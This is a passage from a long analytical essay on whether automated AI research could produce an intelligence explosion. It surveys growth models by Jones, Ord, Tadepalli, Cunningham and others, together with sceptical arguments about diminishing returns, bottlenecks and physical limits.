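AI changes the equation because computers can supply the researchers. Suppose machines do all the research, and let *A* now be their efficiency, meaning the amount of research work they do per unit of computing power. If *C* is the computing power available, the supply of research labour is

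L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, this is the basic equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β, which leads to an asymptote whenever λ is greater than β. Each gain in efficiency enlarges the automated workforce, and growth speeds up if the larger workforce, after allowing for duplication, more than offsets the greater difficulty of finding the next idea. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, *r* is 1.2. If β is 0.9, *r* is 0.8, and growth in the same fully automated laboratory slows down.

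Growth can accelerate slowly even when the exponent *r* is above 1. The percentage growth rate rises in proportion to *A* raised to the power *r* − 1, so if *r* is 1.2, efficiency has to improve 100,000-fold before the growth rate is ten times its initial value. Efficiency might well reach technical limits before then.

This literature also uses a different quantity, *r*, the "returns to software", which in this model is λ divided by β. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes it as the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2. Both pass 1 at the same point, so either can serve as the test, but their estimates are not interchangeable.

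### More labour or more intelligence

Defining *A* as efficiency avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, but the model then no longer describes growth in intelligence. Doubling efficiency allows the same computers to run twice as many automated researchers, but doesn't make those researchers more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since machines could also do research on making themselves more intelligent, and says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

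The bound holds only if the machines can already do all the research. Tadepalli objects that in the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, and the same claim about copies of a mediocre program would be equally implausible.

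His own model divides AI research into many tasks. Efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of computing power does on the tasks machines can perform, and capability is the share of tasks they can perform at all. The tasks complement each other, so a large surplus of work on one only partly compensates for a shortage on another. He then derives two conditions for an explosion with fixed computing power and a fixed human staff:

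- Efficiency must rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of ideas. If efficiency rises in step with the level of AI technology, this is the requirement already derived, that λ exceed β.
- The share of tasks that only humans can do must shrink fast enough. The required speed depends on how far work on one task can substitute for work on another.

Greater machine efficiency cannot make up for a failure to automate more tasks, and automating more tasks cannot make up for a lack of efficiency gains. Even if machines become almost infinitely efficient, research speed is limited as long as people must still do a tenth of the tasks. If the tasks cannot substitute for each other at all, the human staff can move to that tenth and do ten times as much of it, so research can go at most ten times as fast as it did originally. If substitution is moderately easy (an elasticity of substitution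 of 0.5), the limit is a hundred times. Either speedup would transform the field, but research could not keep accelerating. If machines instead learn to do more and more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computers must be spread over more tasks, and total research labour never exceeds what the people and machines could supply at the start.

Tadepalli's model also shows that an explosion doesn't require full automation. Progress can accelerate indefinitely even if machines never take over every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking quickly enough. This result depends on the share shrinking at a constant rate relative to the level of technology, however small it becomes. If there were a few tasks that no machine could learn, they would eventually limit progress, as in the example. The model also leaves out laboratories' need for computing power to run experiments and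 train new systems, which could slow progress even if both conditions held.

### Adding up the feedback loops

A model with one workforce and one kind of improvement omits most of what happens in an AI company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general test, stated in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same.

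They draw the research process as a diagram in which arrows connect each input to what it helps produce, and each arrow has an elasticity. A feedback loop is a path through the diagram from the efficiency of AI algorithms back to the rate at which that efficiency improves. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strength of the whole process is the sum of the loops' strengths. If that sum is greater than 1, progress keeps speeding up even without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is less than 1, growth slows.

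Their baseline model has two loops. In the direct loop, existing algorithms make further ones easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make more capable systems, which help to improve the algorithms. Suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.5, 1 per cent better algorithms make a system 0.8 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up the improvement of algorithms by 0.5 per cent. The second loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and the total is 0.9. Because the total is below 1, the system improves itself but progress slows. If more capable systems become better research assistants, so that 1 per cent more capability speeds up the improvement of algorithms by 0.7 per cent, the total becomes 1.06 and progress accelerates.

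The earlier exponent is a special case of this sum. The direct loop contributes 1 − β, the loop through automated labour contributes λ, and together they make 1 + λ − β. The advantage of the general version is that the elasticities need not be constant and nobody has to know the exact formula for research. It is enough to measure how strongly each stage responds at a given moment, although some of these responses are very hard to measure. (Their rough calibration with data up to 2026 gives a total below 1.)

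The total can also fall as progress continues. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of building a model much more than others, which could cause what they call growth spurts. Imagine that training a system consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. Training still needs 50.5 per cent of the original computing power, so overall efficiency has not quite doubled. Further gains in the same process would achieve almost nothing. A measurement taken during the spurt could put the total above 1, but the total would fall below 1 once the other process used most of the computing power.

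A spurt could also have narrow effects. The loop requires only that machines get better at improving algorithms, and a computer can often check the results of that work automatically. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which this ability accelerates but the abilities that matter to the wider economy do not. Such a case would meet the mathematical condition for acceleration but would not produce the break in human history that the singularity hypothesis also requires.

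In other loops, more capable AI raises revenue or economic output, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. When several stocks build up together, simple addition no longer works, and the condition for an explosion is that the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities exceeds 1. This eigenvalue is a single number that measures how strongly the stocks amplify each other's growth.

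Economic loops can make up for a weak software loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces an asymptote within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, and it is better evidence that the loops can reinforce each other than for the six-year figure.

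Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of full automation, conclude that machines able to produce everything, including more machines, would raise the growth rate dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not bring it about on its own. On this view, the feedback loop Good described, in which machines design better machines, may be weaker than the one in which machines build more machines.

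### Faster than exponential, with no asymptote

Under the basic equation, any growth faster than exponential has an asymptote. Ord shows that this follows from choosing a power of *A* for the right-hand side and is not true of feedback in general.

Ord's test adds up the time each gain takes. If progress at capability level A happens at rate f(A), a small gain takes its size divided by f(A). If the times for all gains, from the starting level to infinity, add up to a finite total, the curve has a vertical asymptote once that much time has passed. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The next table applies it to three rates of progress, and each entry is the time capability takes to rise tenfold.

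| Rise in capability | Rate = A | Rate = A log A | Rate = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.3 | 0.29 | 0.0009 |
| All later rises together | unlimited | unlimited | 0.0001 |

In the first column, each tenfold rise takes the same time, which is exponential growth. In the last, the times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a fixed period. In the middle column, which is the new case, each tenfold rise takes less time than the one before, so growth eventually overtakes any exponential. But the times shrink too slowly for their sum to converge, so capability eventually reaches every finite level but never becomes infinite.

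Growth of the middle kind could arise if the rate of progress depended on the number of automated researchers multiplied by the logarithm of that number, because each researcher benefited slightly from the discoveries of all the others. Ord derived this equation and then discovered that Kurzweil had preferred it for a similar reason. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, considered a mathematical singularity unlikely because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

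Ord concedes that the range of equations between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that a little duplicated effort could push a process out of it. He would have considered this range a minor point if the equations had not left out the time each feedback cycle takes.

### Generation time

The equations so far treat feedback as instantaneous, with every tiny gain in capability immediately speeding up the next. Actual AI systems improve in steps, because each new system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can contribute to the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Similarly, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap.

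Capability cannot become infinite in a finite time if generations never get shorter than some minimum, because only finitely many fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. For example, if each generation takes one year and adds the square of its own capability, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in the fifth year. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability stays finite. In the continuous equation with *k* = 1, the same system reaches infinity after one year.

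Doubling time, the more familiar measure, can hide this. In the example it falls from twelve months in the first year to about five weeks in the fifth, and it keeps falling towards zero even though every generation takes a year. Ord therefore argues that falling doubling times indicate faster-than-exponential growth but cannot show that an asymptote lies ahead.

He proves that a step-by-step process has an asymptote if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

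1. **The Zeno condition.** Generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Halving each time is fast enough. Taking a half, a third and a quarter of the original time, and so on, is not.
2. **The boundlessness condition.** Capability must eventually pass every finite level if the generations continue for ever. The gains may shrink, provided their sum has no limit.

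Solomonoff published a model in 1985 that meets both. In it, AI takes over the research that keeps computing speed doubling every two years. This produces the series that Yudkowsky popularized in 1996, in which the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many are complete by the end of year four. Hutter observes that, if the argument is sound, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, because progress would speed up enormously rather than slow down as people usually expect.

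The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the model doesn't need exponential gains in speed. Speed can grow with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation of computers is a hundred times as fast as the first and the hundredth is ten thousand times as fast. If the first generation takes two years, an infinite number of generations then takes about 3.3 years in total. If speed grows only in proportion to the generation number, the total time has no limit.

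The model does need a generation time that can fall to zero for speed to become infinite. If some step, such as making the new chips, always takes a month, the growth is eventually exponential, though still hard to manage. Solomonoff's computers then reach 64 times their original speed by the end of year four and double in speed every month after that. By the end of year five, they are about 262,000 times as fast as at the start.

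Calculations from two of Ord's examples also show that whether growth is singular is a poor guide to whether it would transform the world within a human lifetime. In the first, the generation times are one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. A machine starts with a capability of 1, and each generation multiplies its capability by 2 raised to the power of its current capability. The generation times shrink slightly too slowly to produce an asymptote, but after 25 months the machine's capability is a number with 620 digits. In the second example, generation times shrink a little faster and the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to capability. This growth reaches an asymptote after about 101 years, but ten years before then capability has risen by only about 231 units.

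AI companies improve their software daily rather than in neat generations, and some feedback loops are very short, as when a program rewrites the instructions that control how it works. Ord argues that loops lasting seconds involve only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving a model's initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord shows that a continuous equation with a built-in delay also has no asymptote unless the delay shrinks towards zero.

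The loops that are most likely to keep accelerating may also be the slowest. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration alone: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* ranks their delays in the same order, from software, which has the shortest, to chip production, which requires building new factories. Even if the elasticity in chip production is above 1, the acceleration might therefore take many years to become noticeable.

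### From human speed to a plateau

Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum before machines reach the limits of intelligence. If each generation still improves on the last by a constant percentage, an explosion would pass through several phases:

1. People do nearly all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. Machines take over more of the work and each generation takes less time, so growth is faster than exponential.
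3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed.
4. Improvements become scarce, and capability levels off.

If every generation is 50 per cent better than the last and takes two years, capability grows by 22 per cent a year. If the generation time falls to a month, capability grows 130-fold in a year. This acceleration comes entirely from shorter generations, since each is still 50 per cent better than the last. How far the machines would surpass people depends largely on how long the third phase lasts, which is uncertain.

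The plateau might come well below perfect intelligence. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing power, and a lack of adequate training data for some skills. An explosion could also stall because of some limitation in the system that started it, so two explosions might end at quite different levels. Some writers mistakenly assume that any explosion would end with a nearly omniscient machine.

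Replacing a measure by its logarithm cannot remove an asymptote, so critics who dispute the units of intelligence cannot dismiss singular growth on that ground alone. But the choice of measure can produce an asymptote where nothing dramatic happens. For example, the average time a machine works before it makes a mistake becomes infinite when the machine stops making mistakes, while its reliability only reaches 100 per cent. Ord says the same could happen to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to one half. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test but might still lack abilities that the test leaves out.

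### What a short record can show

Cunningham and colleagues point out, in reply to Good, that self-improvement alone does not imply an explosion. Such feedback is common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. That loop has existed for decades without an explosion. Defenders of the hypothesis therefore have to show that the combined loops are strong enough to produce one, and that they stay strong enough over the range of capability that matters.

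Evidence for this would have to come from measurements, and a short record would not be enough. After one year the three systems in the first table are within 7 per cent of each other, although one will have slowed to half its growth rate by year eight and another will have reached its asymptote. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) treats the problem as statistical, since the basic equation gives a date for the asymptote but not how uncertain that date is or how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth.

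More data would reduce the error, but Ord argues that no finite record can settle whether growth is singular, because that depends on the whole future course of the process. Slow growth can give way to faster growth later, and a spurt can end. The hyperbola that predicted an infinite world population in 2026 failed even though it fitted two thousand years of data. Even three months in which the monthly growth rate rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent would not show that an asymptote was coming. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would increase about 310-fold in a year but remain finite on every later date.

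Ord treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He also wants to know whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how much shorter generations can become. Outsiders can see only part of this, and he suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report how long each generation takes, especially for the two main stages of training.

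## The case that self-improvement slows down

A sceptic can accept the mathematics of feedback and still expect the loop to weaken. On this view, machines will help to build better machines, perhaps for decades, but each round will bring a smaller gain or take longer than the last. Thorstad gives five reasons to expect this:

1. The hypothesis is so ambitious that its defenders carry the burden of proof.
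2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. One slow step can hold up a whole process.
4. Resources and the laws of physics set limits.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

He doesn't say that these reasons make an intelligence explosion physically impossible, only that nobody has offered arguments strong enough to outweigh them.

### How much defenders have to prove

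Thorstad gives the hypothesis a low probability before considering any argument for it, because it predicts very fast growth that continues until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. Such a claim needs strong evidence to become credible, which takes more than showing that the growth is possible or that a few considerations point towards it.

How low the starting probability should be depends on which precedents one counts. Most rapid growth levels off, but hyperbolic growth has lasted a very long time in at least one case. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size over the past million years. This pattern ended in the twentieth century, so it is a precedent for acceleration that lasts a long time and then stops.

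The burden of proof also depends on how far the growth has to go. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He objects to claims of growth through many orders of magnitude, where even a small rise in difficulty at each step adds up. A defender who expects machines to become ten times as productive as the best human researchers has much less to prove than one who expects them to become a thousand times as productive.

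### Research that gets harder

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991 developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. In AI, Tadepalli points out that developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and that they have already corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

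The evidence closest to Good's argument is that the research needed to sustain Moore's law grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad takes the figure from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who describe it as an eighteenfold fall in research productivity, the rate of improvement per unit of research effort.

This figure weakens the case for an explosion less than it appears to. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. Solomonoff's model assumes that chips twice as fast do twice as much research, so a doubling that needs 14 per cent more work still takes only 57 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of two years, the model reaches its asymptote after about 4.7 years instead of 4.

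Leaving duplicated effort aside, progress speeds up if doubling chip performance increases the amount of research by more than 14 per cent, and slows down if the increase is smaller. The eighteenfold fall therefore can't refute an intelligence explosion without a further claim about how well machines turn computing power into research.

Thorstad holds that research yields diminishing returns no matter who does it. This seems right, because any sensible researcher makes the easiest discoveries first. Defenders of the singularity hypothesis can reply that a workforce of automated researchers could grow with each discovery it made, as the human scientific workforce never has, and that enough added effort can more than offset the rising difficulty.

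In software, the gains from research and the growing difficulty of making further gains appear closely matched. Tadepalli collects published estimates of the returns to software, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If machines did all the research and nothing else held it up, progress would accelerate at any value above 1. Erdil and colleagues made the estimate for chess, Davidson and Houlden made one for computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill made one each for computer vision and language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is for how efficiently trained models run.

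| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running trained AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The same ratio is about 5 for transistor counts, so self-improvement through software, which can happen fastest, seems to have much lower returns than slower self-improvement through chips.

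### Whether computing power becomes intelligence

Thorstad claims that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad questions whether intelligence grew by that much.

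Suppose, for example, that ability rises by one unit each time computing power doubles. Going from 10 units to 20 then takes about a thousand times as much computing power, and going from 20 to 40 takes about a million times as much again. For ability to grow exponentially, computing power would have to grow much faster than exponentially.

Ord objects that the linear trend in chess depends on the scale. An Elo rating, the standard chess rating, is essentially the logarithm of a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same programs have therefore improved linearly in rating and exponentially in those odds, and Ord finds it unclear which description is better. In general, progress can show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another.

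Changing the scale weakens Thorstad's argument but doesn't refute it. If a chess program gained 50 Elo points from each doubling of computing power, its strength would rise by a third each time. That is exponential growth, but slower than the growth in computing power. To keep pace, the program would have to gain about 120 points per doubling. Ord's objection also doesn't explain the results for weather prediction or oil reservoirs, where performance isn't measured by Elo rating.

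Tests with a maximum score can understate progress. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, infers diminishing returns from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, because yearly gains fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains in points have to shrink as models approach the top. A model that goes from 90 to 95 per cent gains only five points but makes half as many mistakes.

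Other scales exaggerate progress. Ord gives the example of the average time between mistakes, which becomes infinite when a machine merely stops making them. Efficiency could also exaggerate progress. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so even a system with unlimited computing power might do no better than people on other tasks. Ord compares these cases to a distinction in physics. Early equations for a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, which resulted from the choice of coordinates, and another at the centre, which no change of coordinates removes. An infinite value on a test might likewise result only from how the test assigns numbers.

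The condition for acceleration does not depend on having a correct scale for intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues note that one can renumber capability in any way without changing the strength of the feedback loop. If capability responds twice as much to better algorithms on a new scale, research responds half as much to capability, and the two changes cancel. Acceleration depends on how much faster research goes when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, which a history of chess ratings can't be used to measure.

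### Doing a task and improving at it

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that greater capability would speed up research very much. He expected machines to surpass people within thirty or forty years, but he thinks the usual argument confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to get better at it. Deep learning had made machines much better at recognising speech and objects, but this did nothing to improve deep learning itself, and people still had to work hard to improve the algorithms. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning, and IQ scores (without the usual re-standardisation) rose only slowly over a century.

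The speech example no longer represents AI in general, because machines can now design algorithms to some extent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of large language models by 1 per cent. The link Walsh found missing therefore exists, though a 1 per cent saving is not evidence that it is strong.

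Walsh's other main objection is to the assumption that something special happens when machines reach the human level. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people were less special than they had supposed, and Walsh expects AI to be another such case. He also asks which human the machines would have to match, since the most intelligent person is far above the average. Some defenders answer that only people can design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes the conclusion, because people may be intelligent enough to build a superhuman machine but not one that could start an intelligence explosion.

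A defender of the hypothesis can concede that the human level is not a threshold in intelligence and still argue that it is an economic one, because people currently do the research. Once machines can do the same work, the number of researchers depends on the number of chips, not on how many people a company can hire and train. Walsh is still right that reaching this point guarantees nothing. He cites the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that each advance in understanding a natural system such as the mind requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. If the problems get harder faster than the machines improve, a larger workforce only delays the slowdown.

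### The slowest step

Suppose that developing an AI system takes 100 days, and machines learn to do 90 days' worth of that work instantly. The rest still takes 10 days, so development is ten times faster and can't get any faster unless the remaining work also takes less time. The first speedups save the most time. Doing the 90 days' work ten times as fast cuts the total to 19 days, and doing it a hundred times as fast cuts it to about 11.

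Thorstad takes the example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and applies it to the parts of an algorithm. He expects the same problem in hardware, where progress depends on mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. Machines may speed up all of these, but they are very unlikely to make them thousands of times faster overnight.

A bottleneck of this kind limits the speed-up, but the limit may be high. Research at ten times the normal pace would still fit a decade's progress into a year. The limit rises if machines take over more of the work. When they can do half of the remaining ten days' work, development becomes twenty times as fast as at the start. To make it a thousand times as fast, they would have to leave only about two and a half hours of the original hundred days' work. Someone who expects an explosion must therefore expect machines to take over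 nearly all the work, including the parts that are hard to automate.

Even the steps that machines do well can stop contributing to further improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, small programs that run calculations on AI chips. If kernels are already 50 per cent efficient, no amount of intelligence can more than double their efficiency. Other algorithms, however, have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so.

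### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Experimentation is the step in AI research most likely to stay slow. Testing an idea requires training models, which takes computing power, and automated researchers would produce ideas much faster than anyone could test them. Whether this slows progress depends on whether thought and computing power are substitutes or complements. Substitutes can largely replace each other, as gas and electricity can in heating a house. With complements, more of one adds little without more of the other, just as a tenth cook adds little to a kitchen with one stove.

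The elasticity of substitution measures this, with 1 as the dividing line. In the table, thinking and computing power start with equal weight, then thinking increases while computing power stays fixed. Each entry shows how many times greater total research effort becomes.

| Increase in thinking | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
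| 100-fold | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000-fold | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many automated researchers are added. Whitfill and Wu prove that if the elasticity is below 1, better software alone can cause an explosion only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without AI.

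Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between the two from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If the two are good substitutes, a company should respond by buying much more computing power per employee. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they obtained an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that computing power is not a major obstacle to self-improvement.

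They then tried a second model, because researchers may learn little about a large system from experiments on a small one, and useful experiments may have to grow with the leading AI models. In this version, the relevant input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI model, and the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

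The first estimate, 2.58, depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the cost of computing power. They report similar results in all their checks, but when they calculate that cost differently, they get 0.89. This is below the dividing line of 1, although too close to it to be clearly different.

A bigger problem with the estimate near zero is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how staff numbers responded to wages. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Even the ratio for a single year is in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for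 research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. An error that stayed the same every year would have little effect on the estimate, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the error stayed the same.

Later work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, separately supports the view that gains from better algorithms depend on a model's size. It finds that these gains have raised the efficiency of initial training about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show why this is a problem for a loop that runs on software alone. In their example, capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and computing power. If both start at 100, capability is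 10,000. Doubling both raises it to 40,000, and the usual method of accounting gives better algorithms half the credit. But doubling algorithmic quality alone leaves capability at 10,000. Past progress in algorithms could therefore be a poor guide to what they would achieve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

The best reply is that more intelligent researchers could choose experiments more carefully and so need fewer, or could learn from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their second model. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth of the full size, the same computers can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion. Machines would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and Gundlach's result suggests that some improvements barely show up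 in small models. More efficient algorithms don't help either, since they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the full-sized model in the same proportion, and companies use what they save to build larger models.

### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies most of these models, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A computer can do a huge calculation almost instantly, but people must still decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

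Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, support this with American economic history. They estimate that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. On their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, and it has done so for a long time without a growth explosion. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports Jones and Tonetti's projection that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

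These dates depend heavily on how quickly automation spreads. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that in Jones's fastest scenario economic growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, and predicts at least 30 per cent because automation will come sooner. History is a weak guide to the speed of automation, since earlier machines took over particular tasks and did not help choose the next ones. Still, weak links explain how AI research could accelerate for years before the rest of the economy did. Jones adds that the dangers could come before that wider acceleration, because a system superhuman only at programming could help someone attack the financial system.

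### Physical limits

Every growth process in nature eventually stops, and Thorstad illustrates this with Moore's law. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more electricity, which produces more heat than a chip can safely handle. A new chip factory also costs billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, and at that size quantum effects begin to interfere. Engineers may find ways around some of these obstacles, but he expects growth to slow in the meantime.

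Walsh adds limits that no engineering can remove, such as the speed of light and undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve. Many solvable problems are also far beyond any realistic computer. If each additional item doubles the number of possibilities to check, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. In practice AI systems use shortcuts that find good answers without checking everything, but Walsh points out that the quality of those answers has limits too.

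None of this shows how far the limits are above human intelligence. The same laws apply to human brains, and Walsh accepts that electronic machines probably have much more room to improve than biological ones. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to the maximum, or that the maximum must be far above it.

The ceilings Ord lists might be far apart. At the top, even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose games stacked against it, and could not predict some chaotic systems. Somewhat lower, a civilisation confined to the solar system has one star out of roughly 200 billion in the galaxy, and would take a very long time to reach many others. Progress might also stop much earlier if systems became too large and complicated to improve easily. We can't tell from the laws of physics whether to expect a ceiling a thousand times above the best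 human researchers or one at only twice their level.

### Measurements that would decide

Much of the dispute depends on numbers that AI companies already have or could collect, and the most important may be how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and 49 per cent of them produced an explosion, though he warns that this isn't the probability of one. Efficiency growth alone accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where it was slowest and in 85 per cent of the fifth where it was fastest. His model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments.

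The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is just as sensitive. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, they estimate that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for progress to sustain its own acceleration. From engineers' own reports, which probably overstate the gain, they estimate that the recent increase was about 9 per cent per point. But they also list an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year. Using that in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent gain would be enough. Gundlach's 2.5-fold figure for the largest models raises the threshold to about 18 per cent.

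Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to test whether thinking can replace experiments, which better data on efficiency would not show. Companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Varying the number of AI agents instead of people would be cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost as much as doubling both, the sceptics would lose their best argument about bottlenecks. If it achieved almost nothing, a company with a million automated researchers would still be limited by its computing power.

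Such a trial would need experiments of several sizes, because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Researchers would also need to repeat it with each new generation of AI systems. Managers who say today that more researchers would not help are thinking of researchers like the ones they have. Better researchers might need fewer experiments.

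## The case that intelligence needs culture, bodies and economies

Most of the sceptics discussed so far accept that an intelligent machine could work on its own design, and doubt only that it would keep making progress. Other critics reject this account because they think people became powerful by combining their brains with inherited knowledge, hands, instruments and trading partners. In their view, a machine that matched only the brain would lack much of what produced that power. They disagree about which of these additions matters most, and several accept that machines could acquire it.

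### A mind in a sealed box

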